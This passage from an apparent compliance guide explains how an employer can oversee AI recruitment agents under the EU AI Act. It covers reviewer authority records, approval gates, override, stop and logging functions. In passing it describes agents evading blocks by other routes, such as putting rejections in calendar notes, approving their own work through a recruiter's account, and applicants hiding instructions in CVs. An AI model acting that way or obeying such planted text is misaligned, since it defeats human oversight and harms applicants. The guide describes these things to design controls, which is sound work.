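Agents that work in sequence can produce a serious error even if no single step looks serious. Suppose the employer uses four agents. The first converts CVs into plain text, the second summarises them, the third ranks the applicants, and the fourth writes to them. The first agent drops a table listing one applicant's last two jobs. The second therefore reports a four-year gap, the third ranks her near the bottom, and the fourth sends her a rejection. The last three agents handled their input correctly, so a reviewer who checked any of them alone would find nothing wrong.

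Small error rates also add up across agents. If each of the four agents is right 98% of the time and their errors are independent, about 92% of applications have no errors. Of 3,000 applications a month, about 230 have at least one.

The European Commission's draft guidelines would classify these four agents as one system, and oversight should treat them as one too. The employer can start from each consequential effect, such as a rejection, and trace backwards through every step that leads to it. The reviewer's approval should come immediately before that effect, and the reviewer needs to see the original CV. If the screen shows only the summary with the four-year gap, the reviewer will probably agree with the rejection.

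The same weakness occurs outside recruitment, for example in invoice processing, which is not normally a high-risk use. Nannini and colleagues describe finance agents that extract data from invoices, compare it with purchase orders, route the invoices for approval and trigger payments. A manager who approves such a payment can see that the amount matches the order. If the agent copied the account number from a forged invoice, the manager won't notice unless the screen also shows where the number came from.

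Repeated small actions can also add up to a larger decision that nobody made. If the agent carries a low score over from one vacancy to the next, an applicant may have no chance of any job with the employer, even though each rejection concerned only one post. Similarly, an agent that needs approval for refunds above €100 can pay the same customer €90 ten times without approval. Limits and alerts should therefore be based on totals for each person affected, across all the agents in the chain.

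### Long tasks

Agents can now complete tasks that would take a person days. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks this with the 50% time horizon, which *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines as the time people need for software tasks that an AI system solves with 50% probability. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) put it at up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The paper found that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, a roughly tenfold increase each year. If that pace continued until the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027, the horizon would be close to 300 hours, or more than seven working weeks.

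The 27 hours is how long a skilled person would need. An agent may finish much sooner, which leaves less time to intervene. The figure is also for tasks the model fails half the time, and the tasks it completes 99 times out of 100 are much shorter.

Fithian gives another reason for caution. A reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems showed that tasks get hardly any harder for AI as the time a person needs for them rises from 2 to 30 minutes, but get steadily harder outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's tasks are also largely about software. An employer cannot use the figure to decide how long a recruitment agent may work alone and should test the agent on the tasks it will do.

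The figures do show that a check at the end covers more and more work. Suppose the employer asks its agent to revise the selection criteria for 40 vacancies and then rank all the applicants again. Early on, the agent treats a degree as compulsory where the job advertisement lists it as desirable, and every later step depends on that mistake. A recruiter who read the criteria before the ranking began could find the mistake in minutes, while someone who saw only the final ranking would have to retrace the whole task.

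A long task therefore needs a review point after the agent has made its plan, and another before it changes anything outside its own workspace. If the agent works on a copy of the applicant database, the employer can discard all its work up to the second point. The agent should also stop and ask before departing from the plan the recruiter approved. Checking at fixed intervals, such as every four hours, is less useful because the agent could send all its emails between two checks.

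Longer tasks also take longer to review. If checking a piece of work takes a tenth of the time a person would need to do it, a 27-hour task requires 2.7 hours of review. An employer that gives the agent ten such tasks a month needs 27 hours of reviewer time each month.

### Changing the review points later

The inventory goes out of date whenever the vendor adds a tool or the employer gives the agent a new permission. Reviewers' corrections are another reason to update it. The Ethics Advice Mechanism statement of November 2026 calls for learning from near misses as well as failures, and a wrong rejection that a recruiter stops in time is a near miss. If most of these wrong rejections involve scanned CVs, the employer should review scanned CVs more closely.

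The statement also allows for lower-risk applications to move faster. If months of careful checks find almost no errors in the interview bookings, the employer can reasonably check a smaller sample of them. It should be more careful about ending human approval of rejections, because the provider's instructions may require that approval and the change could end the exemption for an agent in use before December 2027.

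## Writing the record of each reviewer's authority

After choosing its review points, the employer has to decide who works at each one and what that person may do. Many companies write only a sentence such as "AI generated outputs shall be subject to human review". Loring and Baptista (2026) report in *The Difference Between an AI Control and a Description of One* that versions of this sentence appear in policies, contracts and risk assessments. It may well be accurate, since somebody probably does look at something, but nobody can check it because it is almost impossible to prove wrong.

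Manheim and Homewood (2025) warn that rules requiring "human oversight", including the AI Act, risk writing vague or inconsistent ideas of oversight into law. An employer can still use precise words in its own record of each reviewer's authority.

One way to do this is to replace the vague words in "a human reviews the output." "A human" becomes a person or the holder of a role, "reviews" becomes a power such as overriding, and "the output" becomes one action from the inventory. The result might be, "Hanna Weiss may shortlist any applicant whom the agent proposes to reject, without anyone's consent, before the email goes out." An inspector could disprove this by finding that Weiss has left the company, that the shortlist button doesn't work, that her manager insists on being asked, or that the emails go out before she sees them.

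The employer should also find out who makes the decisions now, because the official answer may be wrong and copying the organisation chart into the record would hide that. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) gives an invented example of an agent that pre-approves discounts and takes its permissions from the company's software. The agent correctly blocks a new regional director, but it cannot detect that the company relies on somebody else who has no formal authority in the system. If recruiters always ask an experienced colleague before they restore a candidate, the employer can train that colleague and make her a reviewer, or it can tell the recruiters to decide for themselves.

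### The fields

In the table below, "duty" marks something the employer must actually do, such as training its reviewers, not something it must write down.

| Field | Why it matters | Duty or good practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewer, by name or role | An inspector can find and question the person | Duty to assign oversight to people, Article 26(2) |
| System and version | Someone who knows one agent well may not know its successor | Duty for the system; the version is good practice |
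| Actions covered | Gaps show which actions nobody oversees | Good practice, unless the provider's instructions list the actions |
| Powers: disregard, override, reverse, stop | A reviewer may hold one and lack another | Duty to give the necessary authority, Article 26(2) |
| Limits | They show where one reviewer's authority ends and another's begins | Good practice |
| Information available | Nobody can judge an application from a score alone | Probably a duty, as part of "necessary support" |
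| Time allowed | It shows whether the caseload is realistic | Probably a duty, for the same reason |
| Escalation route | Problems reach someone who can act on them | Good practice, though Article 26(5) requires the employer to suspend use and report in some cases |
| Deputy | Oversight continues during absences | Good practice |
| Training and its date | It shows whether the reviewer learned about this version | Duty to assign trained people; the date is good practice |
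| Who granted the authority | It shows that someone entitled to grant the power did so | Good practice |
| Start and end dates | They show who had authority on the day of a disputed decision | Good practice |

The Act does not define "necessary support", but it is hard to see how a reviewer without enough time or information could have it.

A private set of company controls has similar core requirements. In *EU AI Act*, Saxton (2026) matches one of these controls to Article 26(2). That control covers who reviews, what information they have, and what authority they have to override or stop, and it also requires training. The other fields in the record are mostly useful when something has changed or gone wrong.

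The reviewer's powers need the most care in the record. Disregarding an output means deciding without it, for instance by reading the CVs and ignoring the ranking. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, would also let reviewers pause an agent and revoke its access. A paused agent keeps its accounts and can resume, while an agent whose access is revoked cannot reach the email system or the database, even if it does not respond to a stop command.

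The record should also state which powers a reviewer doesn't have. If the entry for "reverse" is blank, a recruiter who discovers a mistake can't tell whether she lacks the power or somebody forgot to fill it in.

A reviewer's powers are separate from the agent's. *CAGE-1* (2026), a framework for evaluating enterprise agents, warns against treating user access and agent access as interchangeable. If the agent works through a recruiter's account, it gains every power she has, and the log may not show which of them restored a candidate.

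Each agent also needs its own record. AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* recommends setting oversight requirements separately for each system, even for technically similar systems, because their use and effects may differ. A recruiter who is authorised to override the recruitment agent does not automatically have authority over an agent that schedules shifts.

### A record for the recruitment agent

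In this invented record, the recruitment agent books interviews by itself, but its rejections wait for a recruiter's decision. Some entries are the same for all three reviewers. Each oversees release 4.2 of the agent. The managing director, Clara Munk, granted their authority on 25 November 2027, and it runs from 2 December 2027 to 1 December 2028. This is version 1 of the record.

| Field | Hanna Weiss, recruiter | Luis Prieto, hiring lead | Joost Bakker, operations manager |
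| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actions covered | Rejections and interview bookings for her vacancies | Rejections and bookings for all vacancies | Everything the agent does |
| Disregard | May decide an application without the agent's ranking | May set aside the ranking for a whole vacancy | May tell staff to work without the agent |
| Override | May shortlist an applicant whom the agent proposes to reject | The same, for any vacancy | No power over individual applications |
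| Reverse | May cancel a booking or reopen one rejected application | May reopen a whole batch of rejected applications | May restore files that the agent has changed |
| Stop | May pause the agent, but not restart it | May pause the agent; must agree to a restart | May stop the agent, revoke its access and, with Prieto's agreement, restart it |
| Limits | One application at a time; at most 60 reviews a day; reopens only while the post is vacant | Reopens only while the post is vacant; must read the CV before rejecting anyone a recruiter has shortlisted | May not change the selection criteria |
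| Information | Original CV, job requirements, the agent's reasons | The same, plus all results for a vacancy side by side | Alerts, logs and monthly results for all 3,000 applicants |
| Time allowed | Six minutes a case on average; unread rejections stay unsent | One working day to examine a suspect batch | 15 minutes to respond to an alert |
| Escalation route | Prieto for suspected patterns, Bakker for technical faults | Bakker for faults, Munk for disputes | The vendor, Munk and, where Article 26(5) requires it, the market surveillance authority |
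| Deputy | Emil Sund | Aino Laine | Nadia Ferri |
| Training | 15 November 2027: the agent's known errors, automation bias, practice cases | 16 November 2027: the same, plus comparing results across a batch | 17 November 2027: stopping and restarting, reading results by age and sex |

The second recruiter has an entry like Weiss's for the other vacancies, and each deputy has a full entry as well.

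Suppose Weiss notices on a Tuesday that the agent has dropped the last page of every scanned CV. She shortlists the applicant she is reviewing and pauses the agent, neither of which requires anyone's consent. Monday's batch of 120 rejections has already gone out, so she passes the problem to Prieto, who reopens all 120 applications and has recruiters check the ones with scanned CVs. Bakker revokes the agent's access and reports the fault to the vendor. The agent restarts only when Bakker is satisfied that the repair works and Prieto agrees.

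Each of the three reviewers can pause the agent, because the employer loses a few hours if the pause is unnecessary, but applicants could lose their chance of a job if it comes too late. Restarting the agent requires two people because it can bring the harm back.

Bakker has no power over individual applications, but only he can stop the agent completely. He may know nothing about recruitment, so the record gives him the decisions he has the training and information to make.

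### What a vague version leaves out

The employer could instead have written, "The HR team reviews AI-generated rejections and escalates concerns to management where appropriate." This version is shorter and easier to keep accurate, and it identifies the department involved. But it lacks the information needed to answer most of the questions that come up when something goes wrong.

| Question | From the vague version | From the full record |
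| --- | --- | --- |
| Weiss wants to shortlist an applicant and the department with the vacancy objects. What happens? | Unclear, because "reviews" could mean only commenting | The applicant goes on the shortlist, and only Prieto can change that, after reading the CV |
| The agent malfunctions while Bakker is on holiday. Who can stop it? | "Management" | Any reviewer can pause it, and Nadia Ferri can stop it |
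| A batch of rejections proves wrong after the emails have gone out. Who can correct it? | Unclear, because it mentions only review and escalation | Prieto, for posts that are still vacant |
| A recruiter approved 200 rejections in one day. Is that acceptable? | Unknown, because there is no caseload | No, the limit is 60 |
| Did the person who approved a rejection on 14 January 2028 have training for that release? | Unknown, because "the HR team" may include untrained people | Yes, if the name in the log matches an entry in force on that date |
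| Who decides whether to report a risk to the authority? | Unknown | Bakker, or Ferri in his absence |

Loring and Baptista note that an escalation path is useless if the person at the end of it cannot suspend the system. "Management" may mean, for instance, a head of department who has to ask the IT team to stop the agent and doesn't know whom to phone.

### Naming people, roles and contractors

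Most employers will want the record to include both a description of each role's powers and a dated list of the people who hold the role. The description stays accurate when people change jobs, while the list shows whether a particular recruiter has had the training but goes out of date whenever someone resigns. New recruiters should get the powers only when they have finished their training and their names are on the list. For a company with three reviewers, a single table like the one above is enough.

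The list is personal data about employees, so the employer should restrict access to people who need it. Every reviewer needs to be able to look up who can stop the agent, but not who has failed a training test.

Article 26(2) refers to "natural persons" rather than employees, so a contractor can be a reviewer. But the employer remains the deployer and must ensure the contractor has real authority. If an agency's contract describes its recruiters as giving "recommendations", they may be unable to override anything, even if the employer's record lists that power. The contract and the record should use the same words for the same powers, and the authority should end on the day the contract ends.

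It is better for an agency to pay its reviewers by the hour, because a recruiter who earns a fixed sum per case loses money by reading carefully. ICO's *Human review*, part of the UK regulator's audit guidance, recommends checking that an outside company carries out its reviews at the appropriate stages and as directed. The guidance concerns UK law, but an employer in the EU can use the same check.

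### Deputies, shifts and absence

Deputies act as reviewers when they step in, so they have to meet the same requirements as the people they replace. Each deputy needs their own training date and account. If Sund uses Weiss's password while she is away, the log will record his decisions under her name.

The record should state when a deputy takes over. "In Weiss's absence" is clear if she is on holiday, but less so if she is in a meeting when an alert arrives. A time limit works better for alerts. If Bakker hasn't responded within 15 minutes, the alert goes to Ferri. Only Munk, who granted the authority, should be able to appoint another deputy. If reviewers could delegate their own powers, an overworked recruiter could hand them to an untrained assistant.

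An agent that never stops runs for 168 hours a week, so if Bakker works 40, he is on duty for less than a quarter of that time. The employer can set up a rota with several operations managers, or run the agent only when Bakker or Ferri is at work. For recruitment, the second option has little downside, because interview bookings can wait until morning.

The employer also has to decide what happens when no reviewer is available. Rejections already wait for a recruiter, so if Weiss and Sund are both ill, the backlog grows but no rejection is sent before a recruiter has read it. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to set limits on reviewers' capacity and add reviewers when queues grow. Without such a rule, whoever comes back first is under pressure to clear a backlog of several hundred cases quickly.

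One person shouldn't hold two roles that are supposed to check each other. If Prieto were Bakker's deputy, he could propose a restart in one role and agree to it in the other, so the employer chose Ferri as deputy.

### Second signatures and disagreements

When a reviewer's authority depends on a second signature, the record needs an entry for each signatory. It should also state what happens while the second person is deciding and if that person never replies. If silence counted as consent, the second signature would only delay the action. In the example, the agent stays stopped until Prieto or his deputy agrees to a restart.

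When two reviewers disagree, the simplest rule is to apply the option that is easier to undo until somebody settles the matter. If one recruiter wants to reject an applicant and another wants to shortlist her, the application stays open. If Weiss wants the agent paused and Prieto doesn't, it stays paused. Prieto settles disagreements between recruiters within one working day, after reading the CV, and Munk settles any disagreement that involves Prieto.

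Seniority alone shouldn't settle a disagreement. Prieto may know more about hiring, but Weiss may be the only one who has opened the file. Both should write down their reasons, because repeated disagreements about the same kind of case often mean the selection criteria are unclear.

The two-person rule in Article 14(5) leaves employers less choice for remote biometric identification. Where the rule applies and there are two reviewers, either one can prevent any action by refusing. An employer that let the senior reviewer decide alone would break the rule.

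The ICO recommends a process for reviewing decisions again and overturning them if, for example, a single reviewer has gone "rogue". The recorded start and end dates of that reviewer's authority show which decisions somebody needs to check.

### Reviewers whose targets reward approval

Prieto's job is to fill vacancies, and his bonus might depend on filling them within 30 days. Reopening a batch of 120 applications could delay him by a week, so the bonus would give him a reason not to do it, even though the record authorizes him to.

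To remove this conflict, the employer has to change more than the record. It can exclude from the 30 days any time a reopened batch takes, stop linking the bonus to speed, or give the power to someone without such a target. It should then add a line to the record such as "Time spent on reopened applications does not count towards his hiring target", which Prieto can point to if his manager complains about the delay. The ICO expects reviewers to be independent and able to influence senior decisions, and recommends that their job descriptions reflect their reporting lines.

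Weiss has a milder version of the same problem. The limit of 60 reviews a day protects her from overload, but if her manager treats it as a quota, she will feel pressure to finish 60 even on a day full of difficult cases.

### A comparison with the code for general-purpose models

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has much more detailed rules on dividing up responsibility. This part of the code is voluntary and meant for developers of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the obligations it covers. An employer that uses a recruitment agent is not one of them and does not have to follow the code.

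The comparison is still useful, because the code deals with a level that an authority record can miss. Weiss, Prieto and Bakker oversee the agent, but somebody also has to oversee the arrangement itself. The employer might adapt the four responsibilities in Measure 8.1 of the code as follows:

| Responsibility in the code | Possible equivalent for the recruitment agent |
| --- | --- |
| Ownership: managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | Munk, who delegates daily decisions to the three reviewers |
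| Support and monitoring: helping with risk management and checking on it | The compliance officer, who has no hiring targets |
| Assurance: reporting on whether the measures are adequate | Internal audit or an outside auditor |
| Oversight: supervising the whole process | A committee of the supervisory board |

The division resembles the older "three lines of defense" model, which separates the managers who handle a risk from the specialists who monitor it and the auditors who check both. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, describes the model as best practice in industries such as finance and aviation and proposes it for AI companies, where it is not always clear who is responsible for managing risk.

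On 28 October 2026 the European Commission published its report on how to interpret these parts of the code. It concentrates on Measure 8.1 as the part most in need of clarification, and combines a legal analysis with practices from other safety-critical industries. It ends with recommendations and a detailed checklist for dividing responsibility. The checklist is for model developers, so an employer would have to adapt it.

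Two of the code's ideas transfer well to the employer. A company is presumed to have met Measure 8.1 if, among other things, the executive in charge of monitoring risk is not also responsible for the business activities that create it. This is a good reason for the employer not to let Prieto audit his own department's rejections. Measure 8.2 also requires developers to provide enough staff, money, information and computing power to the people responsible. A compliance officer who has to monitor 3,000 applications a month cannot do so without access to the results.

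The code can't replace an authority record, though. It allocates responsibility for risks across a whole company, while an authority record has to state whether a particular recruiter may put an applicant back on the shortlist. A small employer may not need the extra layer. The code lets smaller developers give the oversight role to one member of the supervisory board instead of a committee.

### Keeping the record up to date

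The record becomes inaccurate whenever a reviewer changes jobs or the vendor changes the agent. The employer should therefore decide in advance which events require a new version of the record.

| Change | What to do before the new arrangement starts |
| --- | --- |
| A reviewer leaves, changes jobs or goes on long leave | End that person's authority and access on the same day; appoint a trained successor |
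| The vendor adds a tool | Keep the tool switched off until a reviewer has authority over the new actions |
| The vendor replaces the model | Test the agent again, update the list of known errors and retrain the reviewers |
| The vendor changes the instructions for use | Check that each reviewer's powers and information still match them |
| The employer wants to use the agent for something else, such as promotions | Repeat the legal classification, then write a separate record for the new use |
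| The caseload rises well above the plan | Add reviewers or reduce the number of applications the agent handles |

A corrected spelling or a new telephone number doesn't need a new version.

Model updates are easy to overlook because the screen may look the same afterwards. AESIA recommends paying special attention to training when a new release changes the data or the model. If release 5.0 reads scanned CVs well but confuses part-time with temporary jobs, Weiss's training from November 2027 will lead her to look for the wrong mistakes. The employer should ask the vendor for a contractual commitment to announce such changes in advance.

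A change of purpose can also alter the employer's legal role. Saxton's framework requires a company to recheck whether it is a provider or a deployer whenever the purpose, branding or system changes. The person who maintains the record is well placed to notice a change of purpose, because it usually means new actions and new reviewers.

Because the record has an end date, the employer has to review it once a year, even if nothing seems to have changed. If the employer misses the date, the reviewers' authority formally lapses while the agent continues to work. The employer can prevent this by setting a reminder for a month earlier and pausing the agent if nobody has renewed the record in time.

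Under Measure 1.3 of the code, developers who update their safety framework must add a version number, the date, and a changelog that describes how and why they changed it. The employer can do the same when it updates the record. An entry for the recruitment agent might read: "Version 2, 3 April 2028. Sund replaces Weiss, who has moved to payroll. No change to powers." The employer should keep version 1 unaltered. If it contains a mistake, a dated correction is safer than an unmarked edit, which could look like an attempt to mislead an inspector.

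The Act doesn't require this record, so it sets no retention period for it. The employer should keep each version at least as long as the logs from the same period, so that an inspector can match each approval to the entry in force on the day it was given. It should also keep each version for as long as an applicant can bring a discrimination claim, which depends on national law. Under the code, developers keep certain technical documents for ten years, but that period is hard to justify for a list of named recruiters, since data protection law doesn't allow a company to keep personal data longer than it needs to.

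### Paperwork and blame

Managers may object that people will fill in a record with a dozen fields for each reviewer once and never read it. This happens often enough to take seriously. Loring and Baptista accept that a well-documented process can still be ineffective, and they separate the promises in a policy from the mechanism that carries them out and the evidence that it worked. An authority record alone provides only the promises.

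The best way to keep the record from becoming useless paperwork is to use it in daily work. If the IT team sets up accounts from it, a mistake soon shows up because a recruiter finds she can't do her job. The employer can also keep the record short by leaving out agents and actions that can't seriously harm anyone; the example above fits on two pages.

The worry about blame is more serious. A junior recruiter whose name appears beside "may override" is easy to blame when the agent wrongly rejects someone. The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they barely control, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

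But a vague policy does not protect that recruiter. Her name is in the log, and if the policy contains only the words "the HR team reviews rejections", her employer can later claim that she should have caught the error. The full record lists what she could see, how long she had and what she was not allowed to do. If she approved 140 rejections on the day of the mistake, the limit of 60 is evidence that her employer overloaded her. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that a reviewer can appear ineffective because the interface hid the evidence she needed, and advises organizations to "assign responsibility only where control exists".

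This protection depends on who writes the record. An employer could give Weiss broad powers in the record, enter six minutes per case and then expect her to finish in one. She should read her entry before it takes effect, be able to refuse it or add a comment, and keep a copy. Fines for breaching Article 26 fall on the deployer, not on an employee who reviews for it, but the Act doesn't prevent an employer from disciplining her. She could rely on a sentence in the record that rules out discipline for honest mistakes.

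## Building the approval, override, stop and logging functions

The authority record for the recruitment agent lets Hanna Weiss pause the agent but not restart it. This holds in practice only if her pause button works and the software blocks her from restarting the agent. Every other power in the record depends on software in the same way.

Permissions come first, because an approval is worthless if the agent can approve its own actions. Developers can then build the hold on each action, the intervention functions, the reviewer's screen and the log.

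Article 14 makes the provider responsible for most of these functions, but the employer has to connect them to its staff accounts. If the provider's agent can't hold an action, an employer that controls the agent's connection to the email system may be able to add a hold there, provided the provider's instructions allow it. In the examples below, a program called the "gate" holds actions. Every action that affects anyone outside the agent's workspace has to pass through it.

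### Permissions and the agent's own account

Most companies manage staff accounts in an identity system, which checks who is logging in and what they may do. The IT team enters the powers from the record there as permissions. These are the main ones:

| Permission | Weiss | Prieto | Bakker | Agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Propose a rejection | No | No | No | Yes |
| Approve a rejection, or shortlist the applicant instead | Her vacancies | All vacancies | No | No |
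| Reopen rejected applications | One at a time | One or a whole batch | No | No |
| Pause the agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Restart the agent | No | Only with Bakker | Only with Prieto | No |
| Revoke the agent's access | No | No | Yes | No |
| Change these permissions | No | No | No | No |

An IT administrator changes the permissions, and only to match a record that the managing director, Clara Munk, has approved. Each permission should have the same end date as the record, so that Weiss's powers lapse after 1 December 2028 even if nobody removes them.

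The identity system can usually confirm that Weiss is authorised to approve rejections, but it may not record which vacancies are hers or how many cases she has decided today. The gate has to check those limits.

The agent needs its own account, with permission to read applications, write rankings and propose rejections, but not to send email. Only the gate's account can send email, so the agent cannot send a rejection by itself even if the model doesn't follow its instructions. This is one way to build a limit that the system cannot override, as recital 73 describes.

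The agent could still approve its own work through a person's account. If it runs in a browser on Weiss's computer while she is logged in, it can click "approve" itself. The agent should therefore run on a separate machine. For extra protection, the gate can require Weiss to touch a physical security key for each approval.

A blocked agent may also try another way to do the same thing, because agents adjust their plans to the results they get. An agent that cannot send email but can write calendar invitations could put a rejection in an invitation's notes. The gate has to cover every tool that reaches other people, and invitations can use a fixed template so that the agent does not write their text.

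If the agent starts other agents, each of these sub-agents needs its own account, with no more rights than the agent that started it. With a shared account, the log could not show which of them acted, and Bakker could not cut off one without cutting off all of them.

### Holding a rejection until a person approves it

An approval has to apply to one exact action. Suppose Weiss approves "the rejection of applicant 1187" and the agent then rewrites the letter. The approval would still look valid, although she never saw the new text. The gate can prevent this with a hash, a short code calculated from the data. Changing even one character of the letter produces a different hash.

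Here is how the gate would handle one rejection on Tuesday, 11 January 2028:

1. At 9:00 the agent proposes to reject applicant 1187 for a warehouse job because her CV doesn't mention a forklift licence. It submits the letter, the email address and its reasons.
2. The gate saves a copy that the agent cannot change. It calculates a fingerprint from the letter, the address, the applicant's documents, the job requirements and the agent's release number.
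3. At 10:12 Weiss reads the saved copy and approves the rejection. The gate checks that she has authority over this vacancy and has not reached her limit of 60 reviews.
4. The gate stores her approval with the fingerprint, her name and the version of the authority record. The approval is valid for one letter and expires after 24 hours.
5. At 10:40 the applicant uploads a forklift licence.
6. At 11:00, just before sending the letter, the gate recalculates the fingerprint from the current data. The two fingerprints differ because the applicant's documents have changed. The approval is now void, and the letter stays unsent.
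7. The case returns to Weiss with the new document highlighted. At 11:25 she shortlists the applicant.

If nothing had changed, the gate would have marked the approval as used and sent the letter. It must do the final check and the marking as one indivisible step, or two copies of the program running at once could both send the letter. If the gate crashes just after the marking, nobody knows whether the letter went out. A unique number on each letter lets the email system recognise and discard a second attempt.

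The fingerprint should cover the action itself and the facts that Weiss relied on. If developers leave out the applicant's documents, the new licence won't void the approval and the rejection will go out. If they include the applicant's place in the ranking, almost every new application will void approvals for the same job, and reviewers will have to decide the same cases repeatedly.

The expiry time depends on how quickly those facts can change. A day is reasonable for a rejection, while an approval to pay a supplier might last an hour. When an approval expires, the case should go back to the reviewer before any letter is sent.

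Weiss may also want to approve the rejection but correct the letter. The gate then calculates a new fingerprint from her version and keeps both texts, so the log shows what the agent wrote and what the applicant received.

### Disregarding and overriding the agent

DIN's contents page for the draft oversight standard, prEN 18229-3, lists separate clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and on moving the system to a safe state. Developers should also build these as separate functions, because each changes something different.

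To let a recruiter disregard the ranking, the screen should hide the scores and sort the applications by date or at random. If the list stays in the agent's order, the people at the top will still look like the best candidates. Later steps must ignore the ranking too. If Prieto sets it aside for a vacancy, the agent may book interviews only for applicants whom a recruiter has selected. Recruiters also need this function when the agent is not working, so it must work while the agent is switched off.

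When Weiss overrides the agent and shortlists applicant 1187, the gate cancels the pending rejection and changes the application's status. It should do this directly, without passing her decision to the agent as an instruction that the model could misread.

The override also has to last. If the agent ranks everyone again that night and can overwrite Weiss's decision, the applicant will be back among the rejections. The database should prevent the agent from changing any status that a person has set.

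### Reversing an action

Nobody can unsend an email, so undoing its effects requires a compensating action, which is a new action that makes up for the earlier one as far as possible.

| Action | What the software can restore | Compensating action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ranking | The previous ranking | None, if nobody has acted on it |
| Interview booking | The free slot in the calendar | A cancellation message and an offer of another time |
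| Rejection | The application's open status | A correction email and a place in the next interviews |
| Deletion of a file | The file, if a backup exists | A request to send the documents again |

If Weiss discovers on Wednesday that the agent misread a CV and that Tuesday's rejection was wrong, changing the status back to "open" is not enough. The applicant still believes she has been rejected and may accept another job. The reverse function should therefore prepare a correction email and alert the hiring manager, who may be about to offer the post to somebody else. The correction is a message to an applicant, so it needs its own approval. The employer should write the template in advance, because a poorly worded correction could seem to promise her the job.

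A compensating action shouldn't harm somebody else. If another candidate now has the interview slot the applicant should have had, the employer should add a slot rather than take that one away.

Prieto can use his power to reopen a whole batch only if he can find every case with the same fault. If release 4.2 drops the last page of scanned CVs, he needs a list of all rejections in which that release read a scanned CV. The gate can produce this list only if it has recorded the release and document type for each case. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft of the international logging standard ISO/IEC 24970, requires logs to let people trace connections between events where this is necessary to manage risk.

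### Stopping the agent

Typing "stop" into a chat window is only another instruction to the model. Even if the model obeys, letters may be waiting in a queue and sub-agents may still be working. A full stop has to reach all of these, in roughly this order:

1. The gate refuses every new action from the agent and its sub-agents. This takes effect at once and needs no cooperation from the agent.
2. The identity system disables their accounts and cancels their access tokens, temporary passes that let software in without logging in again. Some systems accept a token until it expires, so each one should last only a few minutes.
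3. The gate freezes queued work, including approved letters, scheduled bookings and automatic retries.
4. The operations team shuts down the running programs, using a list of everything the agent has started.
5. A separate recovery program completes or cancels any half-finished steps.
6. Bakker receives a report of what has stopped and what nobody can recall, such as an email that has already gone out.

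The recovery program needs its own account because the agent's account no longer works. Suppose the agent has emailed an applicant an interview time but hasn't added it to the interviewer's calendar. The recovery program adds the entry, because the applicant will turn up. If the agent has made the calendar entry but not sent the email, the program deletes the entry. The employer has to set a rule like this in advance for each action with more than one step, because otherwise the records will contradict each other after a stop.

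A pause uses only the first and third steps, so the agent can resume quickly after a false alarm. After a full stop, the gate should void all earlier approvals, because reviewers may have relied on information that the faulty agent had misread.

The stop function must still work when other parts of the system fail. If the reviewer's screen runs on the same server as the agent, one fault can disable both. Bakker therefore needs another way to close the gate, such as a separate control page or an administrator he can phone at any time.

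AESIA, the Spanish agency, recommends that every high-risk system have a mechanism for immediate deactivation, whether people approve its actions in advance or check them afterwards. It also expects a business continuity plan so that the work can recover. The employer receives about 750 applications in a working week. Without the agent, reading them takes 75 hours at six minutes each, but the two recruiters have only 60 hours for reviews. The backlog therefore grows by 150 applications a week, and someone also has to book the interviews by hand. If the employer has no continuity plan, managers will press Bakker to restart the agent before anyone has repaired it.

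### The reviewer's screen

The top of the screen should show what will happen if Weiss approves: the exact letter, the recipient, the sending time and any other effects, such as closing the application. A button that sends a rejection is better labelled "Send this rejection" than "Approve recommendation", because the first label states what the button does.

Below that, the screen should show Weiss the evidence, with the original CV beside the job requirements and a link from each fact the agent used to where the agent found it. If the agent reports that the applicant has no licence, the screen should show which pages the agent read. A note such as "page 3 could not be read" is more useful to Weiss than a confidence score of 87%, because she then knows where to look.

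AESIA suggests explaining a result through the change that would have reversed it. In its family aid example, the system shows applicants the conditions under which it would have accepted them. For applicant 1187, the screen could show that she would have reached the interview stage with a forklift licence. If Weiss then finds the licence on page 3, she has found the error. The software should determine this by rerunning the ranking with the licence added, because an explanation the model generates afterwards may not match how it produced the ranking.

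The agent's written reasoning is not sufficient evidence. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The screen can still include the reasoning, but should label it as the agent's own account and place it below the source documents. The agent's summary of a CV needs the same caution, because an applicant can hide instructions in the CV for the model to praise her, and the summary may then do so.

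To reduce automation bias, the screen can hide the agent's proposal until Weiss has read the CV and noted her own view. This takes longer, so the employer might do this only for borderline cases. The reject and shortlist buttons should be the same size and need the same number of clicks, and neither should be preselected.

Different people need different screens. Bakker needs error messages and a list of running sub-agents, while Prieto needs to compare the results for one vacancy side by side. AESIA also recommends adapting the information and language to each type of user. It says interfaces for monitoring AI systems are usually still at an early stage, so an employer should ask for a demonstration before buying an agent.

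### What the law requires of the logs

Under Article 12 of the AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, let the provider monitor the system after sale, and let the deployer monitor its operation.

Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match, and who verified the result. No similar rule requires a recruitment agent's log to name the reviewer. The employer should record the name anyway, because it cannot otherwise match an approval to the authority record.

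Article 19 requires providers to keep the system's automatically generated logs that are under their control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. They must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other EU or national law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial services law requires.

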